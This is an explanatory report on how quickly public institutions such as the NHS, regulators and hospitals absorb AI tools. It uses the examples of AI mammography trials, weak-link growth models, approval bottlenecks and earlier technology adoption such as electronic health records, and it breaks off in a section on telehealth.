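# Can public institutions adopt AI fast enough to capture its benefits?

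## What does it mean for a public institution to absorb AI?

Radiologists in Sweden tested an AI tool for breast screening in a trial of more than 100,000 women. Cancers were found between screening rounds no more often with the tool than with the usual method, in which two radiologists read every scan, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). In Britain, two specialists still read each scan, and the National Health Service (NHS) began recruiting women for its own trial of such tools only in November 2026. That trial will take three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

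A public institution absorbs AI when it uses an existing AI tool to make a service work better. AI developers release better models every few months, but hospitals, regulators, utilities and public research bodies often need years to buy, approve and learn to use a new tool. These institutions treat patients, license medicines, keep water and power running and do much of basic science. Where one of them is a weak link, meaning a step that other steps cannot replace, its pace limits the whole process.

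As of late 2026, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can write and test software, solve hard problems in mathematics and science, and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), drawing on a safety report from February of that year, described systems that excelled in difficult fields but still made mistakes in some counting and spatial reasoning. Some of those gaps may have closed since, but an office still has to test a model on the office's own work before relying on it. There are also narrow tools built for one job, such as the mammogram reader. *AI adoption and diffusion in public administration* (Madan and Ashok, 2023) listed government uses such as process automation, virtual agents, prediction to support decisions, and document review. Current models can do most of this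 and more.

### Absorptive capacity

The standard term for an organisation's ability to absorb new knowledge or technology is "absorptive capacity", which comes from business research. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. For a public body, the term means the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge or technology, take it in and apply it to the body's own work rather than to commercial ends.

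Their central claim is that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows. They base this on the psychology of learning. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because the Pascal students already understood what the programming concepts meant. Organisations learn in a similar way, but knowledge also has to pass between people. An employee who understands machine learning is of limited use to colleagues who cannot follow the explanation.

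An organisation therefore cannot simply buy the ability. A firm may hire specialists, pay consultants or take over another company, but Cohen and Levinthal expected limited results from all of these, because much of the necessary knowledge is about the firm's own routines and people learn it only by working there. A data scientist who joins a screening service has to learn how the service recalls women for further tests, who signs off a result, and which old database staff are afraid to change.

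Neglect can also reinforce itself, a condition Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". An organisation that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to recognise signals that would change its mind about the field. It therefore sees no reason to invest, and catching up becomes more expensive. This can happen even when everyone acts rationally, because an organisation needs some absorptive capacity to see what more of it would be worth.

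It is unclear how far lockout applies to present-day AI. Cohen and Levinthal allowed for an extreme case in which a firm needs no special expertise to use outside knowledge, so its earlier investment makes no difference. A clerk drafting a letter with a general-purpose model that takes instructions in plain English comes close to that case, but fitting an AI mammogram reader into a national screening programme is far from it.

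Zahra and George (2002) divide absorptive capacity into two parts. Potential capacity covers acquiring outside knowledge and assimilating it, or making sense of it. Realised capacity covers transforming the organisation's own ways of working and exploiting the result in daily operation. An institution can have plenty of one and little of the other. A teaching hospital, for example, might run one AI trial after another while its wards work as they did ten years ago.

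Both articles are about firms, and the term has been criticised. *A thematic analysis and critical assessment of absorptive capacity* (2002) criticises researchers for using it as a catch-all for anything to do with acquiring or integrating knowledge. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues (2008) blamed the term's shortcomings on the dominance of statistical studies, which revealed little about what happens inside an organisation. They also noted that earlier critics had overlooked the public sector. They followed three organisations over several years, including an English hospital trust, and concluded that the theory had left out power.

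Their clearest illustration comes from an internet company of about 200 people that bought a rival and found, by accident, that the rival was better at looking after existing customers. The training manager wanted to copy the rival's methods, but the sales manager defended cold calling. Senior management backed the training manager, and the sales manager left. The company already had the knowledge, but a quarrel over careers and beliefs, of a kind that hospitals and ministries also have, decided whether the company would use it.

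Appeals to absorptive capacity can also be circular. If the only evidence that a hospital lacks this capacity is that it failed to use a tool, the lack doesn't explain the failure. The concept explains more when someone breaks it into steps and observes each one separately.

### One tool, from trial result to better service

The mammogram reader has to pass through five stages before it does a British patient any good, and it can get stuck at each.

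**Recognising** a useful tool requires somebody in the service to learn that it exists, match it to a real problem and judge the evidence. In breast screening, the problem is a shortage of radiologists, as Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* notes. The evidence is also strong. In the results that HealthDay summarised, Jessie Gommers and colleagues counted 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screening rounds in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) recounts earlier analyses of the same trial, which found that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%.

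A British service still has to decide whether Swedish results apply to its own clinics and to other suppliers' software. O'Hare's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* offers some British evidence, describing an NHS study of 175,000 women in which AI found more cancers with fewer false alarms. An institution with no one who can assess such studies will either ignore the tool or rely on the supplier's claims, and it may also choose the wrong problem to solve. Joel Hoskins, in the Productivity Institute's *An Old Challenge in the New Era* (2025), argued that politics rewards short-term "shiny projects" over the patient work of finding a service's bottlenecks.

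Procurement is the rules and steps a public body follows to choose, contract with and pay a supplier. It goes wrong when the buyer cannot specify what it needs, or signs a contract that ties it to one company. It can also take longer than planned. Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* reports that contracting overran by four to ten months in an NHS programme to use AI on chest scans.

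**Connecting.** The software must receive images from the scanners and send its findings to the screen where the radiologist already works. Hospitals keep images and records in systems of different ages and makes, including legacy systems, which are old and hard to update or link to anything new. Radiologists may not use a tool that requires a separate login on a separate screen. Connections also make it harder to switch suppliers. According to Tran (2026) in *Who Can Change Course?*, leaving a cloud provider can require rewriting applications, moving large datasets, replacing identity and monitoring services, and retraining staff.

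**Changing the work.** Most of the saving in Sweden came from a new rule about how many radiologists read each scan. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, according to Lund University. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. A hospital that installs the same software and keeps two readers on every scan may find more cancers, but it pays for the software and both readers. The British government is hoping for the same rule change. In its announcement, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, it hopes that one specialist will be able to do what now takes two.

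The NHS has not yet made that change. According to Zhang's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, at least one radiologist will read every scan during the British trial, and the NHS will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice. Xavier argues more generally that public bodies gain from AI when they change routines, structures and governance, and that installation alone does little. Xavier draws on other people's research and offers no new test of the claim, but the design of the Swedish trial makes it easy to believe.

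**Measuring results.** A service cannot show an improvement unless it recorded its performance beforehand. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* advises other parts of government to decide how to measure success, and have the means to do so in place, before starting. Some results also arrive much later than others. The Swedish researchers published the fall in reading work in 2023 and the figures on cancers between screening rounds in 2026. A hospital that looked only at the early figure would know that it had saved time, but not yet whether women were worse off.

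Recognising and buying a tool draw mainly on what Zahra and George call potential capacity. Changing the work and measuring results draw on realised capacity, and connecting the tool takes some of both.

### Adoption, diffusion and realised benefit

Adoption is the decision and act of putting a technology to use in one organisation. The British screening trial does not count as adoption by the NHS. It is a very large pilot, a limited trial that comes before any decision to use a tool throughout an organisation. Diffusion is the spread of a technology across many organisations over time. (Some writers use the word differently: for Madan and Ashok it includes the process by which a tool becomes routine inside a single organisation.)

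Realised benefit is a measured improvement in a service, its cost or its outcomes. Access to a tool or time saved on one task is not enough. If AI saves a radiologist an hour of reading images, patients benefit when that hour is spent diagnosing or treating somebody, or when the service costs less to run. Surveys of how many hospitals "use AI" measure adoption or diffusion, which are much easier to count than benefit, and adoption can be high without any benefit. Even a real benefit may be too small to meet the need. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the start of recruitment to an AI trial but warns that the trial will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

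State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. The British trial, EDITH, shows how long that can take. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* described the original plan to test five AI platforms at 30 sites from April 2025. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), still read "not yet recruiting" that November. The first site, in Cambridgeshire, started recruiting a year later, nineteen months after the planned start. Some of that time presumably went on necessary preparation, but the government had already made its decision and announced the money, so the delay came in carrying it out.

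Whether the radiologists in Cambridge can then fit the software into their working day depends on absorptive capacity. A ministry may have the power and money to put a tool into every hospital in the country, even though hardly any of them can use it well. Similarly, Tran points to regulators that have strong legal powers but too few qualified staff to exercise them. Conversely, a skilled hospital may be ready for a tool that its government cannot fund or authorise.

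### Users and gatekeepers

In screening, the NHS is a user of AI because it wants the tool for its own work. Other public bodies matter as gatekeepers, whose approval others need before they may use or sell something. (Cohen and Levinthal use the word for an employee who brings outside knowledge into a firm.) A company that designs a drug with AI, for example, still needs a medicines regulator to license the drug. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, plays a similar role in British screening. The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* presents its result partly as addressing gaps in the evidence that the committee had identified.

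Public institutions can fail differently as users of AI than as gatekeepers for it. A hospital that is slow to use AI misses the benefits for itself and its patients. A slow gatekeeper delays everyone waiting for its decision, including organisations that were ready years ago, and a careless one can let a bad product into every hospital at once. Many bodies have both roles, and one can affect the other. For example, a medicines regulator that learns to use AI to review applications may also become a faster gatekeeper.

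Madan and Ashok found that most of the literature on AI treats government as a regulator and seldom as a user. Their review of 73 publications on AI in public administration, which left out healthcare, policing and universities, included only seven quantitative studies. Much of what people say about how governments absorb AI therefore rests on case studies and argument.

### Who owns, funds and oversees these institutions

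Regulators are usually public agencies created by statute. Their funding comes from taxes, fees from the companies they oversee, or both, and they answer to ministers, legislatures and courts. Officials can expect an inquiry if they approve a harmful product, but may hear nothing if they delay a good one.

Health systems are harder to generalise about. The hospital trust that Easterby-Smith and colleagues studied is typical of England. It is publicly funded, had 2,500 staff and served over 300,000 people, and central government rated its performance. Most American hospitals are private, and many are non-profit. Insurers and government programmes pay them, and they answer to their own boards as well as to public authorities.

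Many utilities are private too. Private companies own England's water and sewerage systems, and investor-owned firms supply most American electricity customers, though local governments run many of the large American water systems. Utilities get most of their income from customers' bills, and a regulator usually controls what private monopolies may include in those bills. Private utilities and hospitals still belong in this report because public bodies can decide whether they adopt AI. A regulator can refuse to let a water company recover the cost of leak-detection software, and a public insurer can refuse to pay for an AI-assisted scan.

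Public research bodies include universities, national laboratories and government institutes. Some belong to the government but are run by universities or companies under contract, including most of the US Department of Energy's laboratories. Much of their money comes from grants that fund a specific project for a few years, and researchers answer to funders and to the peers who review their work. They can often try a new tool without asking anyone's permission, but it is harder to pay for the engineer who keeps it running after the grant ends.

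## Why could slow institutions hold back the benefits of fast-improving AI?

The most worked-out reason to expect only modest gains from very capable AI for some time comes from economists' growth models that include weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory. The theory is named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026), and better engines would not have saved the shuttle.

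Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the same idea to computing. Someone with a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and neither electricity nor the internet changed that rate for long.

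### The weak-link model

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a collection of tasks that all have to get done. In its simplest form their formula is

$$Y=\left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},\qquad 0<\sigma<1$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $Y_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that people or machines complete, and $\sum_i$ sums over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, an abundance of one task is a poor replacement for a shortage of another. This is because the exponent $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$ is negative, so a task that machines perform in enormous quantity adds almost nothing to the sum, and the scarcest tasks dominate it. If every task but one were unlimited, total output would equal the output of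 that one task.

Suppose AI makes some group of tasks free and unlimited, and those tasks account for a share $s$ of total costs today. Their term drops out of the sum, and output rises by the factor

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

With an elasticity of 0.5, the outer exponent is 1 and the factor is $1/(1-s)$. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1%.

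They also try something much bigger, in which AI does without limit all the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3 that raises output by just under a fifth. At 0.5 it raises output by half, and at 0.75 output more than triples. So the modest forecasts depend heavily on one number. (According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published essay has GDP rising by 19% even if AI replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.)

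There is some evidence that the elasticity between tasks is low. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that tasks must be even harder to substitute for one another. They also note that information technology's share of business income rose to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. All of this evidence comes from older technologies, though, and critics dispute whether AI will behave like them.

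Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. Most of the gain came from handing more tasks to fast-improving machines. By this logic, a hospital or agency that upgrades its letter-drafting model every year but uses it only for letters should expect little from the upgrades.

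The estimate depends on a shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines' productivity grows at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, but that minimum falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported.

### How slowly growth speeds up

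To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop: automation produces new ideas, and new ideas produce more automation. They run this larger model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. These are the results in their draft of March 2026:

| | AI continues past automation | All machines improve as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
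| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

"Infinite" income means that the equations no longer give a finite value, because nothing in them limits growth once machines do every task. The ultimate limits of automation matter surprisingly little at first. In the slower case, the results look the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people permanently keep 3% of them.

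The simulated growth figures are still changing. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a February presentation in which explosive growth took decades to arrive in every scenario. By May, Jones presented a fast path on which growth reached 13% a year by 2040, up from nearly 10% in the March draft. It is safer to rely on these simulations for the general pattern of growth than for any particular percentage.

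They also contain no regulators or procurement rules. The slow links in the model are jobs that may be hard to automate, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Conversable Economist adds organisational and political change to the list of possible weak links, which seems right, but nobody has put those into the simulation. The growth figures therefore don't measure how much delay institutions cause. The same arithmetic applies to institutions, though, and is easier to see in a single decision.

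### A decision that takes 100 days

Suppose a public agency takes 100 days to decide a case. Staff spend 40 days on analysis, and approval takes another 60, including legal review, a committee and a signature. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, it takes 4 days and the whole decision takes 64. Even if AI made the analysis instant, the decision would still take 60 days.

After the tenfold speed-up, all further progress in AI can save this agency at most four more days, while cutting the approval time by a tenth would save six.

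This is the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5. At that value the formula reduces to $1/Y=\sum_i 1/Y_i$, which means that the times for the separate steps add up. Analysis takes 40% of the time, so making it instant speeds up the agency by a factor of $1/(1-0.4)$, or 100/60, which is about 1.67.

The example also shows why the remaining human steps matter more as AI improves. Approval took 60% of the total time before the agency bought its tool and 94% afterwards. Jones describes a similar effect in the job market. Radiologists are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training them. Reading scans is only part of their job, and faster reading can make the other parts more valuable.

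In practice, the steps affect each other more than the example suggests. Good analysis might shorten the approval because the committee sends fewer files back with questions. But the approval could also take longer if the committee now receives 300 pages instead of 30.

### A gatekeeper's queue

A gatekeeper can become slower without working any less quickly. Take a licensing office that can clear 100 cases a week. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the office deals with them one at a time in order of arrival. If $a$ cases arrive in an average week, the average time from arrival to decision is

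$$\frac{1}{100-a}\ \text{weeks}$$

At 90 arrivals a week, the wait is 0.1 week. At 99, it is a full week. A 10% increase in applications makes the wait ten times longer because the office has almost no spare capacity left to catch up after a busy spell. At 110 arrivals, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows by ten cases every week without limit. It passes 500 within a year.

Applicants' use of AI could push an office along this curve by making applications easier to prepare. Each applicant would be more productive but would wait longer.

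When an office is close to its limit, even a small gain in speed also removes most of the delay. At 99 arrivals a week, raising capacity from 100 cases a week to 110 cuts the average time from a week to about a tenth of a week. A gatekeeper in this position therefore has an unusually strong reason to adopt AI itself.

A real office would not let its queue grow forever. It might raise fees, turn away incomplete applications or put urgent cases first. It might also check each case less carefully. This is the most worrying response because decisions would get worse even as waiting times improved.

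### When a fixed delay means a growing gap

In both examples, the slow step determines the overall speed, almost regardless of how quickly AI improves. Fast progress still matters because better tools keep arriving while an institution is deciding.

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents a single scale for AI models, which the research group Epoch AI built from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests. As of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, in a roughly straight line. At that rate, an institution that always runs three years behind the best models would trail them by a constant gap of about 42 points. If progress doubled to 28 points a year and held there, the same three-year delay would eventually mean a gap of about 84 points.

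The pace of AI improvement has changed before. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that it was about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. A hypothetical agency that always needed about 18 months to approve the best model on the market would have started using GPT-4 in September 2024. GPT-4 scores 126 on the index, and the best model available by then scored 137. In April 2026 the agency would have started using o1-mini, which scores 137, when the best model scored 162. Its approval time would have stayed the same, but the gap would have grown from about 11 points to 25.

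This index doesn't measure public benefit. An office that needs summaries of letters may lose little by using an older model, and the narrow tool used to read mammograms in Sweden doesn't depend on the latest general-purpose system. The gap matters most for tasks that newer models can do and older ones can't. An agency also falls much less far behind if it approves a service once and lets the supplier update it after a short test, rather than starting the approval again with each version.

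### AI as a "normal" technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument about slow institutions to society as a whole. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will spread much as electricity and computing did, at the pace that people, organisations and institutions change. In a set of slides based on their joint work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

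In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe several "speed limits" between an AI capability and its use. Companies have to build products around a model, organisations have to change how people work, and everybody has to deal with regulation. A better model does not remove any of these steps, although it might make some of them easier. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that governments promote diffusion, which makes sense if diffusion takes most of the time.

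They do not extend the argument to misuse. A criminal can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Jones likewise warns that weak links may speed up AI's risks while slowing its benefits.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think institutions face a forecasting problem. In a guide to their thesis on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they observe that technical progress has been easier to predict than its effects on society. A health ministry could predict fairly well what models will be able to do in three years and still have little idea how patients and staff will use them.

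So far the economic figures fit their view. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's risks, accepts their account of its slow effects on jobs because growth has been ordinary, unemployment has stayed below 5%, and employment has risen even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. But these figures would probably look much the same in the early years of a faster transition, so they are only weak evidence against one.

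*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the policy organisation Economic Innovation Group, offers some indirect support from American business. It describes research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who studied more than four decades of company data and found that firms get at least as many ideas from each research dollar as they used to, and still turn those ideas into growth about as well. Something else has been holding growth down, and the Economic Innovation Group suspects that new methods spread too slowly from the leading firms to the rest. This is a guess, since Fort and colleagues leave the cause open and an ageing population could also explain part of the slowdown.

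### Can anyone remove the weak links?

Several critics accept the arithmetic but argue that the weak links will not stay weak. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, clearing a bottleneck that holds back a whole economy is very profitable, so inventors should aim at bottlenecks first. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, meaning AI systems that do a person's job and that companies can buy more of. The supply of labour for slow tasks would then no longer depend on the number of people.

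Coey's other main objection is that Jones and Tonetti set the model's parameters using data from decades when machines could not search the scientific literature or propose a hypothesis. If AI makes researchers better at choosing what to try, the old relationship between research spending and new ideas may no longer hold. This is a fair objection to any forecast based on history. However, Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than modeling them, and offers no alternative growth path.

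The blog Bayesian Investor forecast in July 2026 that growth would reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% on Jones's fastest path. Its author expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. The elasticity would then no longer matter much, because the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply, and few would involve human labour. The blog also notes that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

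Even if that forecast is right for the economy, it may not be right for public services. Bayesian Investor allows that something might prevent automation in a few areas, possibly including dementia care, but sets them aside because the economy can expand without automating them. But dementia care is a large part of what a health system does, so GDP could grow explosively while night shifts on dementia wards stayed as hard to staff as they are now.

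Some critics also expect competition to overcome slow adoption. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses a note in which the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that AI may improve itself at a compounding rate without organisations adopting it at a compounding rate. The word "displacement" in the title suggests the reply that faster organisations can replace slow ones. "Schumpeterian" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who saw such replacement as the engine of capitalism. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread.

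Competition is much weaker in the public sector. A start-up cannot replace a country's only medicines regulator, and a water company's customers usually cannot switch to another supplier. There is also little profit in speeding up a committee's decisions, so the money that Coey expects to flow towards bottlenecks may not reach slow public institutions.

Governments have a different advantage because many of their weak links are rules, which people can change. The 100-day agency could let AI handle routine approvals, if the law allows it. It could also exempt low-risk cases from approval. If half of all cases skipped that step and analysis took 4 days, the average decision would take 34 days. Or the agency could start the approval work on the first day, alongside the analysis. Decisions would then take 60 days without any AI, the same as if analysis were instant but approval still came after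 it. Some approvals exist for good reasons, and removing one may do more harm than the time saved is worth. Still, speeding up only the analysis is the least productive of the agency's options.

### Evidence that would separate the two sides

The blog Bayesian Investor uses the arrival of general-purpose robots to test Jones and Tonetti's slower path. If robots can do most physical work by about 2030, that path is probably wrong, since the blog reads it as implying a date in the 2040s or later. Growth will also help distinguish the two simulated paths quite soon, because their annual growth rates differ by about four percentage points in 2030. It will help much less in showing whether the last weak links can ever be removed, because on the slower path that makes no visible difference for decades.

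If the elasticity is below 1, the share of total income spent on AI should eventually fall as AI becomes cheaper, just as the share spent on computers did after 2000. A share that kept rising for decades would suggest that AI was replacing the weak links as well as speeding up the work around them. A rise over a few years would be weak evidence of this, because the share spent on computers also rose before it fell.

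Neither test reveals much about public institutions. A dated record of each step in a decision is more useful. If AI cuts analysis to four days and the total settles near 64 days, approval is still holding up the decision. If approval times fall as well, someone has found a way to automate, bypass or reorganise the approval. Researchers could also compare agencies that bought the same tool, only some of which changed their approval rules, to measure how much of the delay came from the rules. They could track the time between a model's release and its routine use in public bodies over several generations of models. If that lag shrinks as fast as progress speeds up, the capability gap won't widen.

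## How fast have public institutions taken up earlier technologies?

Private factories had a strong commercial incentive to adopt electricity quickly, yet they took about forty years to benefit much from it. New York and London had generating stations by 1881. In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to fasterplease's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Devine (1983) calculated in *From Shafts to Wires* that they supplied 78% by 1929. The large productivity gains came only in the 1920s.

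The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer". A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove belts at a single speed, so owners stacked the floors around it, as History News Network recounts. Many early buyers of electric motors simply put one where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them remove the overhead shafts, build on one storey and arrange the machines in the order the work required. These changes usually required a new building, so owners whose old building was still sound had good reason to wait.

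### Costs first, gains later

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, built a model of this pattern. An organisation that adopts a technology as broad as electricity or computing has to retrain people and redesign its work. These are investments, but its accounts rarely record them as such. The usual measure of productivity growth is whatever growth in output remains after subtracting the growth in inputs:

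$$g_A = g_Y - s_K\,g_K - s_N\,g_N$$

Here $g_Y$ is output growth, $g_K$ and $g_N$ are the growth of capital and labour, and $s_K$ and $s_N$ are their shares of total costs. While staff are redesigning the work, their hours count in $g_N$ but the new process they are building is not counted in $g_Y$, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later the new process raises output but is not counted in $g_K$, so measured productivity growth is too high. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape.

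Suppose an agency's 100 staff close 1,000 cases a month, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the process. Output drops to 900 cases a month that year, then rises to 1,200 when the ten return. The redesign raises output by 20%, but an evaluation during the first year would show a 10% loss, and one that compared only the first year with the second would show a gain of a third.

In the published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level after correcting for hidden investment in computers and software. They infer that investment from stock-market values. Hospital trusts and tax offices have no share price, so nobody can use the same method to find out whether their productivity dips or by how much.

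### American hospitals and the HITECH Act

In 2009 only 6.6% of American hospitals had a basic electronic record system, covering such things as doctors' notes and test results. That year Congress passed the HITECH Act, which paid hospitals to adopt electronic records. By 2019, 81.2% had a basic system, according to *Pre-pandemic assessment* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2023). The share with a comprehensive system, which also helps with clinical decisions, rose from 3.6% to 63.2%.

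Hospitals might have adopted electronic health records without the HITECH Act's payments. To estimate the law's effect, Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for the payments with 851 that were not, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. Adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and by 14.2 afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly rise went from 0.1 points to 3.3, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). The yearly rise therefore increased by about 8 points more among eligible hospitals, which AJMC's *HITECH Act Resulted in Significant Gains in EHR Adoption in Hospitals* reports as the researchers' estimate of the law's effect.

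This is good evidence that the payments worked, though the exact size of the effect is less certain. The law paid acute care hospitals, so the comparison group was other kinds of hospitals, which may have had less use for the software.

The payments bought less than the adoption figures suggest. Hospitals earned them by completing required digital tasks, such as collecting data and adopting secure email. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* describes a "check the box" programme that set no requirements for patients' outcomes and did little for advanced functions. Adler-Milstein and Jha also warned that the systems remained hard to use and to connect with one another, according to Healthcare Dive.

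### England's National Programme for IT

England began earlier and tried to buy the systems centrally. The National Programme for IT, launched in 2002, was meant to give every NHS patient an electronic record by 2010. In 2003–04 the Department of Health signed five ten-year contracts with four suppliers, worth about £5 billion. The auditors' report, the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), compares the plan with what arrived:

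| NHS bodies | Systems in the original contracts | Systems in the contracts by March 2011 | Delivered by March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute hospital trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 |
| Community health services | 152 | 131 | 95 |
| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 |
| GP practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 |
| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

The software was late, and hospitals needed far more tailoring than planned. Two suppliers dropped out, including Fujitsu, which lost its contract after a dispute over whether the department's requests were new requirements or repairs to a system unfit for use. In London the department removed all 1,243 GP practices and about half the acute hospitals from the contract, but saved only £73 million of £1,021 million because the remaining systems cost more to adapt. The auditors concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on care records had not been value for money.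 The department disagreed, pointing out that it paid suppliers only for systems that trusts had confirmed were working.

Hospitals also had to be willing to take the systems. The department had promised one supplier, CSC, that 160 trusts would be available to take its software, but it could not provide that many. This weakened the department's negotiating position when CSC performed badly, according to the UK Parliament's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013). By then the department expected only 22 trusts to take the software.

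The same programme did deliver a broadband network and a system for sharing X-rays, both almost complete by 2011. The auditors don't explain the contrast, but one plausible reason is that hospitals can share images without agreeing on how every ward should write its notes.

Forecasts of future benefits are weak evidence that the programme was following a J-curve, because a failing project can also show costs now and benefits later on paper. In September 2011 the government announced that it would dismantle the programme, but two years later the department was still forecasting £10.7 billion of benefits against £9.8 billion of costs. About two-thirds of those benefits were still to come as of March 2012, the latest count, and for three component programmes the share was 98%, according to the National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement*. Better evidence of a J-curve would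 be that staff were already working differently, but most acute hospitals did not have the software.

### Did electronic records improve care?

English hospitals eventually got electronic records, and about 90% of trusts had them by December 2023, according to NHS England's *Data, Digital and Technology Transformation* (2025). The same report says highly digitised trusts had 13% lower costs per admission, 4.5% shorter stays and 17.5% fewer deaths from sepsis. NHS England's *Preparing the NHS for digital-by-default* later found that large acute trusts in the top quarter for digital maturity were 8% more productive than those in the bottom quarter.

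These are correlations, and a well-run hospital is likely to be good at both using computers and treating sepsis. NHS England adds that trusts gain more when they also redesign the work and train people. Many have not yet done so. In its staff survey, 44% said they had received no further training on the record system after joining their organisation.

Public institutions can also have a system for years before they rely on it fully. When the BMJ asked English trusts in 2026, only 39 of 184 said their clinical notes were paperless, according to BMJ Group's *A paper-free NHS remains a distant reality, suggests BMJ analysis*. Salford Royal started moving its notes off paper in 2000 and has not finished.

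### Telehealth in 2020

Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, had paid for some remote consultations since 2001. With few exceptions, the patient had to live in a rural area and travel to a clinic to make the call, which removed most of the benefit. Remote visits rose from 0.1% of primary care visits in traditional Medicare in February 2020 to 43.5% in April, according to the US health department's *Medicare Beneficiary Use of Telehealth Visits* (2020).

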